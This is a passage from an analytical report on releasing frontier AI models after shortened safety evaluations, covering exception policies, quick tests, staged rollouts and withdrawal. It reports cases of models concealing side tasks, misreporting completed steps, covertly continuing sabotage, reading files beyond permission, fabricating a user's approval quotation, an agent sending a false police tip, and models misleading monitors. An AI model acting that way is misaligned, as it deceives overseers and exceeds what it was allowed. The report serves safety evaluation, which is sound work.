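| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No emergency exception | None | Not applicable | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | State authorities and the public |
| June 2026 order | No exception needed, since access is voluntary | None | Not applicable | Nothing binding | The government, if the developer takes part |
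| Memo M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer | Higher overall risk, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | No end date; yearly recheck | All practices not waived | The budget office within 30 days, and the public in summary |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | No limit | Legal review | Congress, through annual reports |
| Pentagon AI strategy | A board that can waive non-statutory rules | Barriers to speed | No limit | Whatever statute requires | No public notice |
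| Anthropic, 2023 | The company | An extreme emergency | No limit | Consult governments | Governments, and the public where possible |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Small marginal risk | No limit; a new report every three to six months | A Risk Report with four extra subjects | Staff, and the public with redactions |
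| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | No limit | Stay more protective than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk | The public |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Unclear |

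## The checks to finish before release

Most of the written exceptions specify who must approve an early release, but few list the tests that must still be run first. A developer with only hours or days left therefore has to choose the tests itself.

### Choosing tests when time is short

The choice depends on how bad the harm would be, whether anyone could stop or reverse it, how likely the test is to find the defect, and how long the test takes. A developer can combine these into a score per day:

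*p* × *H* × *r* × *s* / *t*

As in the earlier worked example, *p* is the chance that the defect exists, *s* is the share of such defects the test catches, and *t* is the number of days the test takes. *H* is now the net harm from the defect, and *r* is the share of that harm that would happen before anyone could switch the model off or repair the damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones.

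Suppose a developer that hosts its model has two days and four possible tests. The figures are invented and use the same units as the earlier worked example.

| Test | *p* | *H* | *r* | *s* | Score | Days | Score per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated audit for acting beyond permission | 10% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Quick check for catastrophic misuse | 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
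| Expert trial of catastrophic misuse | 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Benchmark of ordinary harmful requests | 20% | 200 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |

The expert trial scores highest of any single test, at 60, but it takes both days. The other three tests also fit into two days and together score 73. But if the expert trial caught 80% of misuse defects instead of 60%, it would score 80 and be the better choice, so the developer should ask people who run such trials for their estimate before scheduling any tests.

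A developer with only one day that chose tests in order of score per day would run the audit, find that the misuse check no longer fitted, and run the benchmark instead. Those two tests total 33, but the misuse check alone would score 40. With so few tests, the developer can easily compare every combination that fits.

The answer changes again if the developer plans to publish the weights, because *r* is then 1 for every defect. The audit and the benchmark would have a combined score of 82, about twice the score of the misuse check.

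If each day of waiting counts as a loss of 5, as in the earlier example, all four tests are worth their delay because each scores more than 5 per day. If the loss is 20 a day, the benchmark is no longer worth its delay.

The example assumes one team running one test at a time. In its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran about a dozen sets of tests at the same time. When tests can run in parallel, experts or computing power may be scarcer than time, and *t* should measure whichever is scarcest.

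### A proposed minimum

Some checks belong on the list whatever their score, because they are quick or because other results mean little without them. No published standard appears to set such a minimum for emergencies. The closest is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code of practice. A developer following it would run lighter, possibly automated tests at set points, such as before giving a model new tools, and a full assessment before putting the model on the market. METR offers the document as an illustration and does not recommend it as sufficient.

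The nine checks below combine published guidance with inferences from incidents and from medicine.

| Check | Basis | Published evidence on time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the model is the one tested | Inference from testing errors | None |
| Test the exact intended use | Published standards for defining the use; inference for testing it | Part of a 24-hour review |
| Compare the model with its predecessor | Company practice; inference as a minimum | Part of a 24-hour review |
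| Run the quickest tests for catastrophic misuse | EU code for the subjects; inference for the short version | 16 hours for one expert exercise |
| Check for deception and acting beyond permission | EU code, under loss of control; inference for the short version | Part of a 24-hour review |
| Test the safeguards | EU code; inference for the short version | Six hours for one successful expert attack |
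| Rehearse switching the model off | Inference | None |
| Confirm that logging works | Inference from guidance on monitoring | None |
| List what nobody tested | Inference from medicine and a research proposal | None |

#### The right model and the right job

A test result applies only to the version and settings that produced it. Someone should check that the model's files have the same digital fingerprint as the tested version, and that the instructions, tools, safeguards and reasoning settings match those used in the tests. This should take hours at most.

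Careful testers still make mistakes here. In September, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan, a company that tests Anthropic's models against attack, had mislabelled some earlier runs. The runs were meant to measure models without extended reasoning, but a change in the default settings had switched it on.

In one of Gray Swan's hijacking tests, Opus 4.8, an older model, produced 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1, because Fable's cyber filter had passed those requests to it. The overall attack success rate of 9.3% therefore mostly reflected Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

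The next check is whether the model can do the job safely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two documents that call for organisations to define a system's intended use: ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on product safety, and the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST. According to the paper, decision-makers should also consider foreseeable misuse, but most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

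A developer can test the intended use quickly if it has kept a sample of real work. During the 24-hour review, Anthropic replayed a week of its staff's coding requests to Mythos Preview and monitored the results. But these requests date from before people had the new model, so they leave out the harder work that people will give it.

#### Comparison with the predecessor

If the older model's results are on file, the developer needs to test only the new one, and the comparison can quickly reveal a decline. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests for agent work at the lowest rate of the models it compared, even though it matched or beat Opus 5 on every hijacking test in the report. These tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, so they don't show how those products would behave.

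Comparing a new model with its predecessor cannot expose a fault that both share. Anthropic gave its models a computer task that began at a login screen but did not give them a password, and every model tried to guess the password in every run. Mythos 5.1 therefore looked no worse than its predecessors, even though the behaviour was unwanted.

Better scores can mislead too. Mythos Preview looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated its tendencies, yet it caused incidents in internal use.

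#### Catastrophic misuse

METR's example framework always covers four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To check for misuse, a developer with a day left could run automated tests of the model's weapons knowledge and hacking skill, preferably on a version that does not refuse requests. It could then give specialists a few hours with the results, which they should spend on whatever the tests left unclear.

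A developer can run a trial with human participants in two days only if it has already recruited them. Such a trial can provide evidence that a benchmark cannot. In the 16-hour biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days.

Quick tests can also give inconclusive results. In Anthropic's automated test of covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range of one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets. A developer in a hurry should decide in advance how to treat such a result. If the harm would be irreversible, it is safer to record the danger as untested and limit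 the model's use as if it had the dangerous ability.

#### Deception and acting beyond permission

The fastest broad test of a model's behaviour is an automated audit by other AI models. An investigator model sets up a situation, plays the user and supplies the tools. A judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen scales. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenarios. It also has a set of about 720 conversation-only scenarios, which are somewhat less realistic but which a developer with a few hours could use.

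The audit found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authority more readily than Opus 5 but ignored explicit limits less often. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, so an audit is hard to interpret without a predecessor's results. Anthropic also lists seven gaps in the audit's coverage, including very long sessions, work alongside other AI agents, languages other than English, and tasks that a model cannot complete without breaking out of its test environment.

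An outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its permitted area, which the internal tests had not caught. The model did this in one of thousands of trials, using a flaw in the partner's set-up. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model did not hide what it did or alter anything outside the test.

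The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is the best evidence of what a short check can do. Anthropic ran the audit and a variant of it that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. But the review found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed, and that it sometimes claimed to have done steps it had not done.

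The review still missed the worst of the behaviour that later appeared in internal use. Anthropic afterwards attributed this partly to the difficulty of simulating long sessions. It also said that rare behaviour takes many sessions to find, that having only a few testers limited the variety of the model's work, and that the deadline led people to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic concluded that it should rehearse the tests on an earlier version of the model, which any developer could do before an emergency arises.

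*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes how AISI tested the same model for sabotage. The model did not sabotage an ordinary research task. When AISI gave it a record in which the sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, covertly in most of those cases. A short check should also include some scenarios of this kind, because a test that always begins with a clean record would have missed this behavior.

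#### The safeguards as users will meet them

Safeguards need to be tested together in the finished product, with every filter and fallback switched on, because they can interact badly. Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse for alignment with its filters on than the underlying model did. The filters sent some requests to older models, which answered ones that the newer model would have refused.

A few hours of expert attack can be enough to find a serious weakness, as AISI showed with GPT-5.5. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, because the result depends on how strong the attacker is. In Gray Swan's coding test, an automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With Fable 5.1's hijacking filters on, about 2% of attempts succeeded. A stronger attacker succeeded in about 13% of attempts, and at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the test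 scenarios, an advantage that real attackers lack. Even so, a developer that tested only with the weaker attacker would have greatly overestimated its filters.

#### Switching off, logging and listing the gaps

Published guidance covers monitoring and incident response in general terms, but no source seems to describe a rehearsed shutdown or give a time for one. A useful rehearsal would measure the time from the decision to shut down until the last session or background job ends, and confirm that users reach the fallback.

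Taking a model down does not undo the work it has already done. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a robotics company that uses an AI coding agent. The challenges they list to relying on a take-down include code already in shipped products and the time between detecting a problem and responding to it.

Staff can check the logs by sending a set of harmless requests through every route, including the fallback model, and confirming that each request is logged in full and that a test alert reaches a person. Some faults are visible only in the logs. Anthropic's monitoring found that Fable 5.1, when it needed a user's approval to delete something, had supplied a quotation that the user never wrote. Anthropic saw this kind of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

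The last document to prepare is a list of every planned test that the developer skipped, stopped early or found inconclusive. Each entry states the harm the test was meant to detect and any limit on use that makes up for the missing evidence. The document could also include the note that Barrett and colleagues recommend on what the decision-maker does not understand.

Someone should compare the list with the original plan and with internal staff discussions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to such discussions and asked it to review a draft of the Mythos 5.1 alignment assessment. According to its review, the published blind spots left out some that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to measure, which is a reason to put them on the list.

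### Fast tests by outsiders

A developer under pressure is a poor judge of which few checks to finish before release. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* proposes that an existing organisation set up a team of one to three people with a ready-made collection of tests. The team would run the tests and publish a report whenever a company released a major model without a substantial system card. The paper suggests starting with two biology benchmarks, a cyber benchmark and Petri, an open-source automated audit.

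Cost is the main obstacle. One of the proposers accidentally spent $6,000 running a single biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro. The team would start testing only after a public release, so it would need early access from the developer to help with an emergency decision. The developer would also have to supply any unreleased version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. But the team would have its tests and people ready before anyone needed them.

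### Results that should stop release

The developer should write down which results would stop the release before it sees any scores. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher score on its biology tests would have triggered the next threshold. METR's example framework gives a specific cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve company policies had conditions for halting a deployment, although Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause.

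No standard lists the results that should stop an emergency release. The following rules are inferences from the cases above. However great the need, the release should not go ahead as planned if:

- the developer cannot show that this is the model it tested, because none of the results would then apply;
- the model does the job no better than the fallback, or no better than nothing if there is no fallback;
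- testers can get substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure through the safeguards that users will meet;
- the model conceals its actions or deliberately gets round a control during ordinary runs of the intended job;
- the developer cannot switch the model off or see what it has done.

The rule on concealment is stricter than Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5.1 despite the invented quotation, because a short test is unlikely to catch rare behaviour. If a model behaves this way in 0.01% of runs, 300 ordinary runs have only about a 3% chance of showing it even once, so a developer that does see it should suspect that it is far more common. This inference doesn't apply to scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, which produce it much more often than normal work does. A model that guesses passwords at a login screen might still be usable for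 a job with no login screens.

Under the rule on switching off, a developer could not publish the weights of a partly tested model. It could still give them to a named organisation that agreed to log its use of the model and delete them on request.

A stopped release can sometimes go ahead in a more limited form. The developer might remove network access or let only one trained team use the model, then repeat the checks that the change affects.

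### The risk that the short list becomes normal

Managers who have released one model after two days of checks will ask why the next one needs six weeks. If nothing visibly goes wrong, they will point to the first release as a success, even though a few months without visible problems is weak evidence about rare faults. Verma and Tkeshelashvili's reading of the Mythos Preview review could add to the pressure, because a developer in a hurry might remember their argument that testing before release cannot be the main means of control and forget that they also call it necessary.

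People under pressure will release models early whether or not they have a checklist, but a written one at least makes them check the safeguards and the off switch.

Developers can also use short checks without replacing the long ones. Anthropic plans to repeat its 24-hour review for future models, but for Mythos Preview it used the review only to control early internal use. The full alignment assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert time. The FDA similarly kept its requirements for a full vaccine licence separate from its minimum requirements for emergency use. A developer that uses the short list should therefore say in its system card that the evaluation is unfinished and keep the remaining tests scheduled.

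These precautions are weakest when the developer alone decides what counts as an emergency, because it could declare one before every launch.

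## When staged deployment helps

A developer that has finished the minimum checks still knows little about rare faults. It can limit the damage they do by releasing the model to a small group first and deciding whether to continue before each expansion. This works best when a single failure does limited harm, people notice failures quickly, and the developer can withdraw the model. The statistical work on staging comes mainly from research on self-driving vehicles. The three restricted releases described below involved AI models, but none is known to have made up for an evaluation that was cut short.

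### Planning the stages

The developer should settle the plan before the first user gets access. The table shows an invented plan for a hosted model that does the job Hugging Face gave GLM-5.2.

| Decision | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | 10 security teams that can check the answers | 100 teams, some of them picked at random |
| Allowed use | Analysing attack records, with no network access | The same |
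| Serious failure | Missing a stolen credential, or touching any other file | The same |
| Length | 1,000 jobs and at least 7 days | 10,000 jobs and at least 14 days |
| Condition for enlarging | No serious failure, and the expert misuse trial is complete | No serious failure, and the outside review is complete |
| Reason to go back | One serious failure, or a gap in the monitoring records | The same |

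The second stage adds users but keeps the same use. If the developer changed both at once and something went wrong, it would not know which change to reverse. The stage's length is set in both jobs and days because the number of jobs determines the statistical evidence, while some harm takes days to appear. Each enlargement also depends on one of the missing tests, since otherwise the developer could keep enlarging the release and never finish the evaluation.

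Rolling back a deployment is harder when users have no alternative. The pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was easier because two other vaccines were available. A team with nothing else to use will argue that one failure was bad luck, and it may be right. That is a reason to define in advance what counts as a serious failure, while nobody knows whose work a pause would interrupt.

### What a clean stage proves

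By the rule of three, after *n* uses without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the next stage is *k* times as large, it has *kn* uses, and at that rate the expected number of failures is

*kn* × 3/*n* = 3*k*

The number of serious failures that could occur in a new stage depends on how many times larger it is than the stage before. A tenfold increase could lead to around 30, whether the developer goes from 100 clean uses to 1,000 or from 100,000 to a million. Doubling could lead to around six, and jumping from 1,000 clean uses to a million could lead to 3,000.

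A developer that stopped promptly after the first failure would see far fewer failures, but a slow response can cancel the benefit of a small step. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, and at that rate the first failure occurs after about 333 uses on average. If the developer takes another 1,000 uses to notice the failure and switch the model off, about three more will occur, for a total of four instead of 30.

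### Adding what people believed beforehand

The rule of three does not account for what the developer knew before the stage began. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, combine that knowledge with the clean record. Aviation already works roughly this way, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Flight tests cannot show that a type of aircraft will be safe for its whole working life, but they can support confidence in a small fleet for six months. Safe operation during those months then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

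The method starts with *P*, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. If it does have one, nobody has to guess how often the fault would appear. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system gets through the first stage without an accident. Its chance of also getting through a stage ten times as large is *x*¹¹, because the two stages together are 11 times as long as the first. After a clean first stage, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the larger stage will be clean too:

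(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*¹¹) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

The cautious assessor then uses the value of *x* that makes this probability lowest. If *P* is 93%, the lowest probability is about 95%. After a first stage of 1,000 uses, the worst case is a fault that appears about once in 4,000 uses. Such a fault has a 78% chance of going unnoticed in the first stage and a 91% chance of appearing in the next 10,000 uses.

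Bishop and colleagues calculate the prior belief that an assessor needs in order to be 95% sure of no accident in the next stage:

| Next stage, relative to all clean use so far | Prior belief needed that no fault exists |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as large | 50% |
| The same size | 82% |
| 5 times as large | 92% |
| 10 times as large | 93% |
| 100 times as large | 95% |

For a tenfold step, the clean stage contributes only about two percentage points, and for a hundredfold step almost nothing. The rest has to come from what the assessor believed beforehand. This is a problem for a developer whose evaluation stopped early, because the missing tests were supposed to justify much of that belief. If the developer is 50% sure that the model has no serious fault, 1,000 clean uses justify only 200 more at this standard.

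The standard is strict because it requires 95% confidence that nothing will go wrong. In an emergency, a developer using the expected-value rule might reasonably accept less confidence. It would at least know how much of that confidence came from the deployment stage and how much it had beforehand.

Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could be very sure that a complex machine-learning system has no faults. They suggest starting instead from confidence that its failure rate is extremely low, which works almost as well for a short early period. In one example, a decision-maker is 80% confident that a self-driving car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the tests will be accident-free. Under these assumptions, the cars can drive three times as much again as they already have. The test uses one car in the first month, three in the second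 and nine in the third. These 13 car-months of driving support 39 more, or about 4.3 months for the nine cars.

A safety record covers a shorter period of future use when the fleet is growing. If the record supports five times as much future use as past use, one clean year covers five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half for a fleet that has grown at a steady rate and keeps growing. An AI developer should therefore cap the number of requests as well as setting an end date, because a popular model could use a month's allowance of requests in a day.

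The calculation holds only if the system and its use stay the same. After an update, the old record still counts if the developer can show convincingly that the change did not make the system less safe, which is hard for a retrained model. A single accident removes all the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues think this is right for the early period, when an acceptably safe car should have no accidents.

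### Three restricted releases in 2026

#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to security partners under the name Project Glasswing. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Checking, disclosing and patching the flaws had become slower than finding them.

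The second stage began on 2 June. It added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including more from the power, water and healthcare sectors, according to mythos.one, a secondary source. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Many of them maintain software that other organisations rely on. Choosing them suited what the first stage had found, because they can fix flaws in their own code, but Anthropic's stated reason was the damage an attack could do.

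The number of vulnerabilities found measures the benefit of the stage. To apply the 3*k* rule, outsiders would also need to know how many uses and serious failures there were.

#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the first stage of its release at the US government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The government approved each of the about 20 companies that got access on 26 June. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the criteria for approval were unclear. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

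Testing continued during this stage, so GPT-5.6 is the closest of the three releases to the situation considered here. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government supported a wider launch unless the extra tests raised concerns. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that CAISI ran tests and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) dated the general launch to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

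The decision seems to have depended more on the government's tests than on the 20 companies' experience. The stage was in effect a short delay during which a few customers could already use the models. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes OpenAI's complaint that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people defending against cyberattacks.

#### Gemini 4 Argon

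Google announced Argon on 30 September and released it first through its Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had introduced the program four weeks earlier as a way for governments and trusted partners to use Google's security tools. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that program members and Google's own teams got a version without cyber guardrails. Google said the model soon found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide, and that earlier frontier models had missed it.

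Google also said it was still adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers and strengthening its protections against cyber misuse and weapons of mass destruction. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The restricted stage had lasted 13 days, the same as OpenAI's.

#### Whether the early stages changed the later ones

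Argon is the clearest of the three cases, because Google said that testers' feedback was shaping the guardrails. It is unclear which guardrails the feedback changed or whether any finding could have delayed the launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely within the few weeks it had hoped for, and neither OpenAI nor the government is known to have announced a change resulting from the preview. Glasswing grew after a successful first stage, but it would probably have grown after any successful stage, whatever the details.

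The earlier incidents with Mythos Preview inside Anthropic are better evidence that staged deployment helps, because they led the company to change the model's training before partners got access. Anthropic could read the full record of its staff's sessions and retrain the model, which made it easier to learn from internal use than from a release to customers.

### Where staging fails

The first use of a system can be catastrophic. Bishop and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose original control system was certain to destroy it. If an AI model could do its worst harm through one user or one stolen copy, giving it to fewer people would make that harm less likely but no smaller, so the 9% rollout under minimax regret would not apply.

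A stage with no failures also provides almost no evidence about defects that are triggered very rarely. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious defect. If the defect would appear once in 1,000 uses, 1,000 uses without a failure lower the estimate to 1.9%. If it would appear once in a million uses, the same 1,000 uses leave the estimate at almost exactly 5%.

#### Delayed and hidden harm

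The 3*k* rule holds only if the developer sees every failure before deciding on the next stage. If it sees only a share *v* of them, the bound on failures in the next stage rises to 3*k*/*v*. With half the failures hidden, a tenfold step could lead to about 60 failures.

A stage can also end before most failures come to light. For example, a model might write code with a flaw that nobody exploits for weeks. If half of such failures are discovered within 30 days, and the chance of discovery is the same each day, only about 14% would be visible at the end of a 13-day stage with steady use. Expanding use tenfold could then lead to about 220 failures. The developer could wait longer, or have specialists look for flaws in a random sample of the code.

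#### Early users who differ from later ones

Developers choose trusted partners first because they are unlikely to misuse the model, so the partners' record is weak evidence about whether others will. The version partners use may also differ from the public one. Google's first outside users had a version without cyber guardrails, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that approved organisations could use versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards. Using such a version can reveal a lot about what the model can do, but it does not test the filters in the public version.

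Evidence from another setting has limited value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example about self-driving vehicles. With 200 clean scenarios in a new setting, the assessor has 84.4% confidence in the vehicle. Another 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raise this only to about 89.9%, where the gain levels off. In that example, the old setting was more dangerous than the new one. An AI release usually moves from a safer setting to a more dangerous one, from vetted professionals to a public that includes attackers, so the early record should count for even less. Adding some ordinary users to an early stage would help, but it would also raise the risk of misuse.

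#### Steps that cannot be reversed, and emergencies that cannot wait

Publishing a model's weights ends the staging, because *k* then has no upper limit. The developer can first run several stages on its own servers, as Moonshot did briefly with Kimi K3, but publishing the weights is still irreversible even if those stages reveal no problems.

In some emergencies, every organisation needs the model at once. Expanding from 50 organisations to 50,000 in tenfold steps, with two weeks at each size before the next step, takes six weeks, which is too slow against an attack that will be over in ten days. If failures show up immediately, a developer that hosts the model could shorten each stage to a few hours. It could also give everyone the model at once but only for the urgent task, although any fault in how the model performs that task would then affect all of them at the same time.

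### Internal use as a stage

A developer's own staff are normally a model's first users, so every release has an internal stage, planned or not. In November 2026, some people at the leading companies were asking whether deployment should stop there. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, perhaps selling products built on them, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

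Internal use has advantages as a stage of deployment. The company knows every user, can record every session, and can switch the model off without cutting off a customer. Criminals cannot use the model unless they steal it or get into the company's systems. Anyone mainly worried about misuse has good reason to prefer internal use to a public release.

Anthropic's spokesperson rejected the wider conclusion, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The break-in at Hugging Face and Mythos Preview's incidents at Anthropic support this, since both happened while a developer was using its models internally. Restricting access protects against dangerous users, but much less against a model that oversteps its instructions on a computer connected to the internet.

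Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it to satisfy monitors. If so, a company could record every session and still undercount failures, making a clean internal stage look more reassuring than it should. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. That would leave more time for testing but also prolong internal use, which needs its own limits on tools and network access.

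A model that never leaves the company that developed it may still help a customer in an emergency. The developer's staff could run the model on the customer's problem and send back the result, without giving the customer access. This would keep the number of people operating the model small. But the customer would have to hand over its data, which Hugging Face avoided by running GLM-5.2 itself.

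## Monitoring, expiry and responsibility

A developer that releases a model before finishing its safety evaluation should decide at the same time how the exception will end. Most existing exceptions, including the FDA's emergency authorizations, don't specify this. No developer has published terms for such an exception, so the terms below are inferences from incident response advice, the law and calculation.

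### Setting the terms

The exception needs a date on which access ends unless someone renews it. The developer can set this date by adding up the time the missing tests will take and allowing a small margin. If the tests need 25 working days, a limit of six weeks is reasonable, but six months is too long.

The case for using the model can disappear before that date. Suppose the emergency causes 5 units of harm a day, the new model averts 90% of that, and each day of use adds 1 unit of expected harm from a possible defect. The model's net benefit is 3.5 units a day, so using it is much better than doing nothing. If the customer then regains a fallback that averts 80% of the harm and has no such defect, the fallback's net benefit is 4 units a day. The exception should end that day, even if the emergency continues and the model has caused no trouble.

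The developer also needs a schedule for finishing the evaluation, with a named person and a deadline for every test on its list of gaps. The tests most likely to force a withdrawal should come first. Missing a deadline should have an automatic consequence, such as halving the number of users, because a developer with paying customers otherwise has little reason to hurry. An inconclusive result should not extend the exception.

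O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree in advance on what would trigger a restriction and who has the authority to order it. For an emergency release, the triggers could include a serious defect found in the remaining tests, a serious failure in use, a gap in the logs and theft of the weights. Short of a shutdown, a developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features or prohibit some uses. In one scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a company learns that agents built on its model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores an old limit on prompts per hour for most customers and lifts it several months later, after identifying the culprits.

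Laws and codes already set deadlines for reporting incidents, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The EU code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

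A short deadline is of little use if nobody reads the logs. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an internal research agent had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. Neither attempt had much effect. But *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the authorities heard about them only months later, apparently because Anthropic had only recently found them in old logs. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa incident prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force. The White House ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents immediately, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The terms of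 an exception should therefore require someone to search the logs every few days and report what they find.

Meanwhile, someone has to rebuild the fallback, which might mean repairing the old tool, applying for access to a rival's model or training staff. The plan needs a budget and a date for testing the result on real work. If nobody rebuilds it, there will still be no alternative on the expiry date, and renewal will be almost automatic.

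### Why withdrawal gets harder

Withdrawing a model usually becomes more disruptive the longer people use it, because they build habits and systems around it. GPT-4o is a well-documented example, although OpenAI was retiring an old product rather than ending an emergency exception.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, with GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again.

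Two studies of posts with the hashtag #keep4o give some idea of what people thought they were losing. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% argued that nothing else could adequately replace it. Both samples come from people who joined a protest, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common such dependence was among users overall.

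OpenAI had a newer model in service when it decided to retire an older one, yet it reversed the decision within a day. Customers who received a model because they had no alternative would have a stronger complaint if it were withdrawn. If the model talks to people in distress, their emotional attachment could add to the pressure to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern in itself.

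OpenAI used the six months between its two attempts to retire the older model to improve its newer models' personality and support for creative work, and it waited until most people had switched. This supports rebuilding the fallback before the expiry date. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026, but Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, so notice alone does not prevent protest. Putting the expiry date in the original terms might work better, because customers would know it before they built anything around the model. The developer could also ask customers to use the fallback for one day every two weeks, so that they find out whether it works while they still have the model.

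### How exceptions become routine

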